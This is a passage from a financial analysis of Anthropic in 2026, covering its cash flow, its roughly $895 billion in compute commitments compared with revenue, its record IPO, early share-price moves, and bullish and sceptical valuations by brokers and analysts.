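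Even widespread adoption wouldn't show for some time whether customers will renew. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, so it can't have had many large contracts old enough to expire by September 2026. Customers who signed two-year agreements in the summer of 2026 won't decide whether to renew them until 2028.

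## Cash on hand and commitments to buy computing capacity

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had agreed to future payments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute. That is about 65 times the $13.8 billion that its customers had committed to spend. Anthropic had more than enough cash to cover the first year of its own payments, but paying most of the rest depends on revenue it has not yet earned.

### Cash flow in the first half of 2026

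Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, despite an operating loss of $693 million. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment. Tully subtracts that spending to get free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

The table shows an estimate of how an operating loss became a cash surplus. The figure for interest and other income is the earlier estimate based on Anthropic's non-cash charges, and assumes the company received this income in cash. The last line is the remainder.

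| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Operating loss | −0.69 |
| Stock-based pay and non-cash donations | 2.31 |
| Interest and other income (estimate) | 1.05 |
| Depreciation and timing of receipts and payments | 1.26 |
| Cash from operations | 3.93 |

Stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion, according to Rijo. If Anthropic had paid its staff that amount in cash, its operations would have brought in about $1.7 billion.

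Payment timing adds to a growing company's cash when customers pay early or suppliers bill late. If a customer buys $1,000 of usage credits in June and uses them in July, Anthropic receives the cash in the first half of the year but records the revenue in the second. If a supplier bills Anthropic in July for compute used in June, Anthropic records the cost before it pays. Customers who pay after they use the service have the opposite effect. On this estimate, the net benefit from timing was at most about $1.3 billion, because the last line also includes depreciation. The benefit would shrink if growth slowed.

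### Cash and liquidity

Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June, a total of $131.7 billion, according to Rijo. Tully gives a total of $122 billion, but Rijo's figure is more reliable because its two parts add up.

The company had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the same date, $9.4 billion more than it still held. If all the money raised arrived as cash, Anthropic had used up less than 7% of it in five years. The share is low partly because most of the money came in recently, including $65 billion from the May funding round.

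On 30 September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity, made up of cash, investments and a credit line, so the increase since June is not all new cash. That would cover 3.7 years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending, but only about two years at the rate Anthropic has agreed to pay over the following twelve months.

### Why the published totals differ

Most of the future payments Anthropic has agreed to make under purchase and lease commitments do not yet affect its income statement. Under GAAP, a company records the cost of compute as it receives the service and adds a lease to its balance sheet when the lease begins. Until then, it discloses the future payments in the notes to its financial statements.

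The October filing gave several overlapping measures of Anthropic's computing commitments and left the total blank, so journalists added up different sets of contracts. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX accounted for $389.9 billion of that, and the other suppliers included Nscale and Lambda.

Kahn's total rises to as much as $750 billion when chip leases are included. The higher figure probably adds a $125.2 billion equipment lease and $150 billion for TPUs, Google's AI chips, between 2028 and 2031 to the $475 billion. The $150 billion is the top of a range that Anthropic estimated, so if this calculation is right, a fifth of the $750 billion was an estimate rather than a fixed commitment.

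*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total, adding the same TPU estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion to other contracts worth $417 billion. It dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

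Both amounts were much larger six months later, on 30 June 2026, when Anthropic had $265.6 billion in purchase commitments and $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. It added about $245 billion of minimum obligations between then and the October filing.

The November amendment gave the first total for all signed purchase agreements and leases, $895.4 billion, which included leases that had not started and deals made after 30 September. Eight days later, a second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

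| Total | Filing date | What it includes | Duration | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases | SpaceX deals run through 2029; other terms vary | Anthropic must pay much of it regardless of use |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts plus the TPU estimate | 1 to 20 years; TPUs from 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion is an estimate |
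| $630 billion | 26 October | Seven service contracts and equipment leases | Varies by contract | Anthropic can't cancel 70% |
| $750 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Varies by contract | Probably includes $150 billion of estimates |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All signed purchases and leases | Nearly all by 2045 | $213.8 billion has exit rights or unmet conditions |

Tully's figures for the seven contracts imply that Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion in commitments. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives nearly the same amount, $441.7 billion, based on its own list of Anthropic's compute contracts, and classes another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

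According to EconoTimes, the $213.8 billion in the amendment covers both contracts with termination rights and contracts that begin only if certain conditions are met, so it is not simply the amount Anthropic could cancel. Even if Anthropic could avoid all of it, $681.6 billion would remain.

The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments because the contracts set no fixed dollar amount. This range is probably an update of the TPU estimate. Including it would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion but would mix signed obligations with a forecast.

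### The main contracts

Anthropic's firmest contracts are with the three large cloud providers. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion a week earlier, in the October filing.

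Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver capacity, so it would pay later if a data center were late. It can also end any of the three contracts if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract allows Anthropic to cancel some portions that Microsoft fails to deliver. These terms would not reduce Anthropic's commitments if its customers stopped buying while the providers delivered as promised.

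Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and at least the first is much easier to leave because either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Under that contract, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Cape Fear Advisors found these terms in SpaceX's prospectus months before Anthropic published one.

That contract would cost $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic could leave with three months' notice, paying about $3.75 billion for that period. If the later SpaceX deals have the same terms, they could account for more than half of the $213.8 billion. SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity with three months' notice if another customer offered more.

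The largest item is the equipment lease, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. That is about $25 billion a year, or 37% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion.

Global Data Center Hub reports that Broadcom's leases with Anthropic also run five years, so Broadcom is probably the lessor for at least part of this equipment. If the two leases are the same, the $42 billion of notes that Broadcom will accept in place of rent would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion. The notes delay the cash payments, but the interest on them makes the chips more expensive. Rijo reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period.

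The cloud, SpaceX and equipment contracts add up to $521.9 billion, or 58% of the November total. Many smaller contracts make up the rest. One is a 20-year lease with TeraWulf, which will deliver about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky in late 2027 and early 2028. Another is a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai. Cape Fear Advisors found this commitment in Akamai's filings but did not find it named in Anthropic's prospectus.

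Some suppliers also help Anthropic pay for computing capacity. Forlini lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, in addition to Broadcom's $42 billion. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A fall in revenue could therefore leave Anthropic short of cash and block that funding when the company most needed it.

### Anthropic Direct

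Under an ordinary cloud contract, the provider supplies the data center and the chips and sells access to them. Under a newer approach called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips itself and places them in data centers dedicated to its own use. Partners such as Fluidstack find the land and power, build the facilities and run them. The first facility opened in 2026.

One motive is independence from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which both supply Anthropic and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could put their own need for compute first. They may also learn about its plans from the capacity it orders.

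The other motive is lower cost. A cloud provider's price includes its profit and an allowance for customers leaving. A long lease reduces that allowance, and the owner can borrow at a lower rate when a tenant has promised years of rent. Anthropic pays less for each hour of compute but has to keep paying when it doesn't need the capacity.

In a hypothetical example, a chip costs $3 an hour under a short contract or $2 an hour under a five-year lease. Over 100 hours, the lease costs $200 however much Anthropic uses the chip. The short contract, which charges only for the hours used, would cost $270 for 90 hours and $150 for 50. The lease is therefore cheaper only if Anthropic uses the chip for more than about 67 of the 100 hours, and a smaller discount would raise that break-even point.

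Anthropic reduces the risk through its stated strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data center's cost, so the early commitment covers the smaller part. The delay also lets Anthropic choose newer chips when the building is ready.

The longest contracts are for buildings and power. Some run for 20 years, four times as long as a five-year chip lease, with prices that rise annually and no limit on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's contract to buy power. If AI computing moved elsewhere or needed much less electricity, Anthropic could return its chips at the end of a lease and still owe many years of payments for the site.

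Tully describes a version of this approach in which Anthropic buys the chips itself. It can't have bought many by June, since its capital spending was $482 million in six months. Anthropic expects capital spending and leases to make up a growing share of its investment in compute, so free cash flow could fall even if the business became more profitable.

### The yearly bill compared with revenue

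The $895.4 billion is spread over nearly two decades, but about half of it, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030. That includes $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Nearly all of the other half is due between 2031 and 2045.

The table compares the yearly bill with third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. It assumes that the $447.5 billion includes the first year's $69.8 billion, that payments are spread evenly within each period, and that Anthropic neither cancels contracts nor signs new ones. Each revenue column assumes that revenue stays at one level. The table excludes the estimated $150 billion to $175 billion that falls outside the $447.5 billion.

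| Period | Yearly bill | Flat revenue ($67.8 billion) | Doubled revenue ($135.6 billion) | Halved revenue ($33.9 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | 103% | 51% | 206% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116.2 billion | 171% | 86% | 343% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $29.9 billion | 44% | 22% | 88% |

If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic's first-year computing commitments alone would exceed its revenue. If revenue doubled, Anthropic could easily cover the first year's commitments but would have little left over in the next three years. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts before 2030, so the lower bill after that year does not imply that compute will get cheaper.

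Anthropic needed about $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute costs to break even in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge. At the same ratio, it would need about $105 billion of revenue to break even in the first year and $174 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Steady growth of about 18% a quarter would be enough for the first year, well below the third quarter's 47%. Revenue had already reached a run-rate of $81 billion in October.

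Anthropic could cover a shortfall with cash for a while. Its adjusted expenses excluding compute were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18.4 billion at an annual rate. The next table assumes that these expenses stay at that rate and that Anthropic can spend all $146.6 billion of its September liquidity. It excludes interest, IPO proceeds and supplier financing.

| Revenue | Surplus or shortfall in first year | Yearly surplus or shortfall, October 2027 to 2030 | When liquidity would run out |
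| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | −$20 billion | −$67 billion | Around August 2029 |
| Doubled | $47 billion | $1 billion | Not by 2030 |
| Halved | −$54 billion | −$101 billion | Around September 2028 |

The doubled case is somewhat too favorable because commissions to cloud marketplaces would rise with sales. The halved case is too harsh because those commissions would fall, and because Anthropic would surely cut spending long before the money ran out. Even if revenue halved, the company would have almost two years to respond.

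Canceling the $213.8 billion of less certain contracts would lower Anthropic's annual bill by an amount that depends on when the payments are due. If those payments were spread in proportion to the whole, canceling all of the contracts would cut the bill for October 2027 to 2030 from $116 billion to about $88 billion a year, still 130% of annual revenue if revenue stayed flat. If the payments all fell in that period, the bill would drop to about $50 billion a year, or 74% of revenue. The SpaceX deals end in 2029, so the actual effect is probably somewhere between the two.

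The second November amendment changes these results very little. It raised the first-year bill to $70.7 billion and the amount due by the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion.

### Fixed costs and scarce capacity

Kahn warns that Anthropic could come under severe financial pressure because it commits to buying computing capacity years ahead, while its customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1 that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

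Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic attributes the fall in compute's share of revenue to sales growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. That share would rise if sales grew more slowly than those costs. If first-half revenue in 2026 had been half as large and the compute bill the same, compute would have cost 110% of revenue instead of 55%.

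Anthropic defends its compute commitments by saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and it admits to underestimating its needs in the past. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* supports this account, describing a scramble for capacity after demand for Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company.

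The $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute in the third quarter is stronger evidence of a shortage than either statement, because a company with spare capacity would not have paid a premium for more. But much of the additional compute probably went to research, so the shortage may have limited Anthropic's experiments more than its sales. Revenue growth also slowed sharply in the quarter when compute expense rose 78%, which is hard to explain if lack of capacity was the main limit on sales.

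Buying too much compute in advance could also cost Anthropic more than buying too little. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, buying too little in advance cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in the third quarter, plus any lost sales. Buying too much could cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic might be able to rent out spare capacity, but a slump in demand for AI would probably leave its competitors with spare capacity too.

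In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that buying too little computing capacity could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning an outcome it expected to beat about nine times in ten.

That rule is sensible, but how well it works depends on how accurate the forecast is. Anthropic's commitments at the time were no more than about $105 billion, and they have since grown more than eightfold. If the company still follows the rule and doesn't count on cancellations or outside money, even its pessimistic scenario must assume that revenue will roughly double within a few years. Anthropic has beaten far more ambitious targets, though it was much smaller then.

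## How analysts and investors valued the figures

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic might seek a valuation of at least $2 trillion. By mid-October, investors at a meeting were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and slower quarterly growth had disappointed some of them, according to a Reuters report that Cape Fear Advisors cited.

Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share in November, then sold about 980 million shares at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

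Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale. Google and NVIDIA paid $10 billion each, AMD paid $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a TSMC company paid the rest. These purchases are weak evidence that $83 was a fair price, because the suppliers earn money when Anthropic buys more from them and had agreed to spend a fixed sum whatever the share price.

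### One share price, two valuations

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.10 trillion based on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, or $1.51 trillion fully diluted. The fully diluted figure also counts shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock and the shares behind Amazon's rollover notes. Cape Fear Advisors calculated a fully diluted total of 18.1 billion shares from the final prospectus.

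Differing share counts had already made coverage of the proposed price range confusing. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that headlines that day gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The fully diluted count is better for judging what a buyer pays for the business, because holders of the promised shares it includes will also have a claim on future profits.

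### The first weeks of trading

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offering price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at $97.17, as worries about AI pushed the main US stock indexes to seven-month lows (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*).

The price then fell below $83. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 in the last week of November. That was probably an intraday price, because MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) implies that the lowest close was above $80. After six days of gains, the shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December. They reached a record $124.17 the next morning but had dropped to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

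The table keeps both share counts fixed. The last two columns divide each valuation by third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, or $67.8 billion.

| | Share price | Value, outstanding shares | Value, fully diluted | Multiple of revenue, outstanding | Multiple of revenue, fully diluted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offering, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion | 16 | 22 |
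| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion | 22 | 30 |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion | 19 | 26 |
| Late November low | $73.85 | $0.98 trillion | $1.34 trillion | 14 | 20 |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $1.60 trillion | $2.20 trillion | 24 | 32 |

MarketWatch gives a market value of $1.58 trillion for 3 December, probably because it uses a slightly lower count of outstanding shares.

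### What a multiple of revenue assumes

Investors use revenue multiples for companies whose current profits are too small or erratic to value directly. The multiple is the product of two other ratios:

value ÷ revenue = (value ÷ profit) × (profit ÷ revenue)

If a company has a 25% profit margin and investors value it at 25 times profit, it is worth 6.25 times revenue. At 22 times revenue and the same margin, investors would be paying 88 times profit. They would pay that much only if they expected revenue or the margin to rise substantially.

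Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Alphabet traded at 8.36 times revenue on 26 October and Meta at 6.66 times. At those multiples, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $180 billion to $226 billion to be worth $1.51 trillion, about three times its third-quarter pace. If its multiple fell as fast as revenue rose toward that level, a buyer at $83 a share could earn nothing from the growth. Alphabet and Meta also have far higher profit margins than Anthropic, so using their multiples assumes that Anthropic's margin will eventually approach theirs.

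Other reasonable calculations give a lower multiple, though still an unusually high one. Using October's run-rate of $81 billion as revenue lowers the fully diluted multiple at $83 a share from 22 to 19. Subtracting cash, which shareholders own in addition to the business, has a similar effect. Anthropic's $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments in June and the $107.3 billion from the two November share sales total $239 billion. Without that money, the business was valued at about 19 times annualized third-quarter revenue.

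Cape Fear Advisors also used the Alphabet and Meta multiples to estimate how much of a listing price pays for future growth. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the share was 62% to 69% for Anthropic, compared with 56% to 65% for Facebook in 2012, less than 20% for Google in 2004 and more than 90% for SpaceX in 2026. By this measure Anthropic's price was high but had precedents, including Facebook, whose early shareholders went on to earn very good returns.

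### A buyer's return over ten years

In late October, Cape Fear Advisors estimated the ten-year return for an investor who bought at a $2 trillion valuation. The estimate depends on first-year revenue, the growth rate in the following years and the company's valuation as a multiple of revenue at the end.

In the valuation, first-year revenue was either $82 billion, if growth kept slowing as it had in the third quarter, or $193 billion, if growth held at 47% a quarter. Revenue then grew at the fastest ten-year pace Alphabet has had since its revenue reached $60 billion. The published returns imply growth of about 18% a year for nine years, which multiplies first-year revenue by about 4.6. The final valuation multiples were those of Alphabet and Meta.

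On the slower path, revenue reaches about $372 billion. At 6.66 times revenue, the company would be worth $2.48 trillion, only 24% more than the buyer paid ten years earlier, which is a return of 2.2% a year. At 8.36 times revenue, the return is 4.5% a year. Both are below the roughly 5% that a US Treasury bond paid at the time with almost no risk. On the faster path, the return is 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

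The next table applies the same method to the offering price and the 3 December price, using fully diluted valuations. It adds a middle path in which revenue grows 30% a quarter for the first year.

| Price paid | First-year revenue of $82 billion | First-year revenue of $136 billion | First-year revenue of $193 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $83.00 a share ($1.51 trillion) | 5.1–7.5% a year | 10.6–13.2% a year | 14.6–17.2% a year |
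| $2 trillion, as in the original | 2.2–4.5% a year | 7.5–10.0% a year | 11.4–13.9% a year |
| $121.04 a share ($2.20 trillion) | 1.2–3.5% a year | 6.5–9.0% a year | 10.3–12.9% a year |

A buyer at $83 would have matched a Treasury bond's return even on the slowest growth path, but would need much faster growth to match it at $121.04.

October's results make the slowest path unlikely. At that month's pace, fourth-quarter revenue would total $20.3 billion even without further growth, more than the roughly $19.5 billion the slowest path allows. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, reports that Anthropic had cut off customers who broke its usage policy in August and September, so they probably contributed little to October's growth. The fastest path is also doubtful, because growth in its first quarter would probably fall short of the 47% it requires.

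The final multiple is harder to defend than either revenue figure. If competition or compute costs kept Anthropic's margins thin, investors might pay only four times revenue in 2036. On the middle path, an investor who bought at $83 would then earn 5.1% a year instead of at least 10.6%. The calculation also leaves out any new shares Anthropic issues to pay staff or raise money, and those shares would lower the return further.

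### The case for a higher price

Several brokers published much higher valuations. Needham, an investment bank, rated the shares a buy with a price target of $150. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) lists Needham among the firms outside the deal, so it earned no fee from selling the shares. Banks that sell shares in an IPO usually wait about 25 days before publishing research on it, so the first ratings came from outside firms.

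Dina also reports an average target of about $116 across the first five buy ratings. The table shows four targets with their main assumptions. The New Street figures come from Seyfferth's *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar* (2026), and Needham's reasoning comes from 中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026). The Melius figures come from 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*, and the Canaccord figures come from 新浪财经's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026).

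| Broker | Target | Fully diluted value | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Street | $105 | $1.90 trillion | Revenue above $500 billion in 2030 |
| Canaccord | $135 | $2.45 trillion | Employers pay for AI out of their labor budgets |
| Needham | $150 | $2.72 trillion | The AI market could reach 10% of a $56 trillion labor market |
| Melius | $155 | $2.81 trillion | Long-term earnings above $5 a share and an operating margin above 30% |

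Needham's assumption implies an AI market of $5.6 trillion a year. To be worth $2.72 trillion at Alphabet's or Meta's multiple, Anthropic would need revenue of $325 billion to $409 billion, or 6% to 7% of that market. That share seems modest for a company that Needham considers a leader with a premium brand and large economies of scale. But if AI reached only 1% of the labor market, Anthropic would need 58% to 73% of all AI spending.

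A market equal to 10% of wages also requires AI to do far more than 10% of the work if it is cheaper than people. If AI did tasks for a fifth of what employers used to pay people, spending equal to 10% of wages would replace half of all paid work, unless much of the money went on work nobody had been paid to do before. Falling AI prices make the target harder to reach, though they also make more tasks worth automating.

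Canaccord makes a similar argument with more evidence from Anthropic's own customers. Its analyst, David Hynes, sees Claude Code as an early sign of what happens when people assign whole tasks to AI instead of asking it questions. Armstrong found support for this in the filing. The top 5% of users on Claude's enterprise plan, who use Claude Code, cost their employers about $1,500 a month each, while those who don't use it cost less than $75. The brokers' case depends on employers spending closer to the higher amount on many more employees. Canaccord also names Anthropic's compute commitments and the durability of its lead as major risks.

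Under Melius's assumptions, Anthropic would need about $383 billion of revenue, almost six times its third-quarter pace. Earnings of $5 on each of 18.1 billion shares would be $91 billion of profit, and the revenue figure follows from a 30% operating margin and the 21% US federal tax rate. Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin was about 8% before the donation charge.

New Street forecasts even more revenue, by 2030, but has the lowest target. It values Anthropic at $1.90 trillion, less than four times its 2030 revenue forecast, so it presumably expects thinner profits than Melius does or allows more for the risk that its forecast is wrong.

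New Street's revenue forecast is also far above Anthropic's own reported target. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company hoped to reach almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. Fortune also warned against relying on market-size estimates and said that serious investors would instead build cash-flow models. These start from a company's present products and contracts, forecast the cash it will generate each year, and give less weight to cash expected later. Anthropic's S-1 put the wages of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion, but such a model would use that figure only to estimate the sales Anthropic could plausibly make.

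The brokers' near-unanimity is not strong evidence that the shares are cheap, because brokers publish few sell ratings on any company. They want business from its management and shareholders. All five early ratings were buys, although Seaport Global started coverage with no rating. When the price slipped below $83, Chittum (2026), in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*, found analysts still enthusiastic. A week later the price was much higher, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that Baird had set a target 13% above it. By 3 December the shares had passed both New Street's target and the average of the early targets.

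### The sceptics

In October, the research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic could be worth as little as $144 billion, according to Constantin. That is about twice annualized third-quarter revenue and only $12 billion more than the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. A value that low makes sense only if Anthropic's future profits are negligible or its debts and commitments consume most of its cash. Either is hard to reconcile with a business whose operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in six months, though it could happen if customers left while Anthropic still had to pay for compute.

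Before Anthropic's accounts were public, Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argued for betting against AI listings in *The short seller’s argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants* (2026). He cited the cost of compute relative to revenue and falling prices. The filing partly rebuts his first point, since compute cost only 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Prices kept falling, as he expected, but usage has so far grown fast enough to make up for it.

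Armstrong admires the business but is wary of a $2 trillion price. He compares Anthropic to a film studio that depends on its next release, because new models replace old ones within months. Investors who pay that price have to believe Anthropic can keep making better models than everyone else almost indefinitely. That requirement may be too strict, because a company can earn a good profit without always having the best product if customers trust it, as they do some film studios after a flop. But Anthropic has few contracts that would keep customers through a long run of weak models.

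Armstrong adds that each new model cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. The Needham and Canaccord argument holds only if usage grows faster than these costs fall, year after year.

### Disagreements about facts and forecasts

Most disagreements about Anthropic's current finances come from differences in timing or definitions. Armstrong said the company made an operating profit in the third quarter, but he relied on a press report published before the amendment, and the amendment showed an operating loss. Mowshowitz judged the company by its cash flow and Tully by its adjusted operating income, but both excluded the revaluation of the notes and found the operating business healthy.

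Mowshowitz estimated Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Tully's $630 billion covers only seven contracts, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due by September 2027, so Anthropic's ability to avoid them matters little at first.

Tully and Mowshowitz accept most of the same figures and disagree mainly about the future, so more detailed accounts for 2026 could not settle their dispute. Tully doubts that any reasonable forecast of sales and margins could justify a value near $2 trillion, given how much spending Anthropic has already committed to. Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more compute and treats the weak third quarter as a temporary result of weaker models. Fourth-quarter revenue will help analysts forecast the first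 year, but the profit margin of a mature AI company may remain unknown for years.

### What the share price can and can't show

An investor who buys at $121.04 a share and wants to earn 10% a year for ten years needs Anthropic to be worth about $5.7 trillion by then. If it were valued at the same multiple of revenue as Alphabet or Meta, it would need annual revenue of $680 billion to $855 billion, or 10 to 13 times the third-quarter pace. The price is therefore good evidence that buyers expect very large growth, although they may be wrong.

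The share price is weak evidence that the accounts are right, because investors work from the same unaudited interim figures as everyone else and can't inspect the metered usage or contracts behind them. An error that overstated revenue could push the price up until someone found the mistake.

The share price also moved more in its first weeks than changes in the business could explain. Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by about $900 billion between the late November low and the record on 4 December, before the company had published its first earnings report since listing. Buyers may have changed their minds about the future of AI, but some trading has little to do with forecasts. The offering covered only about 7% of the outstanding shares, which makes the price more sensitive to a rush of buyers or sellers.

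Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares regardless of the figures in its accounts. The effect on the price is uncertain. SpaceX's shares fell almost 7% on the day it joined in July, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026), a Reuters story.

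Anthropic's share price will still affect its accounts through Amazon's remaining notes. If the shares end the year at $121.04, the fourth-quarter charge on the notes will be about $81 billion, almost the same as the net loss for the first half.
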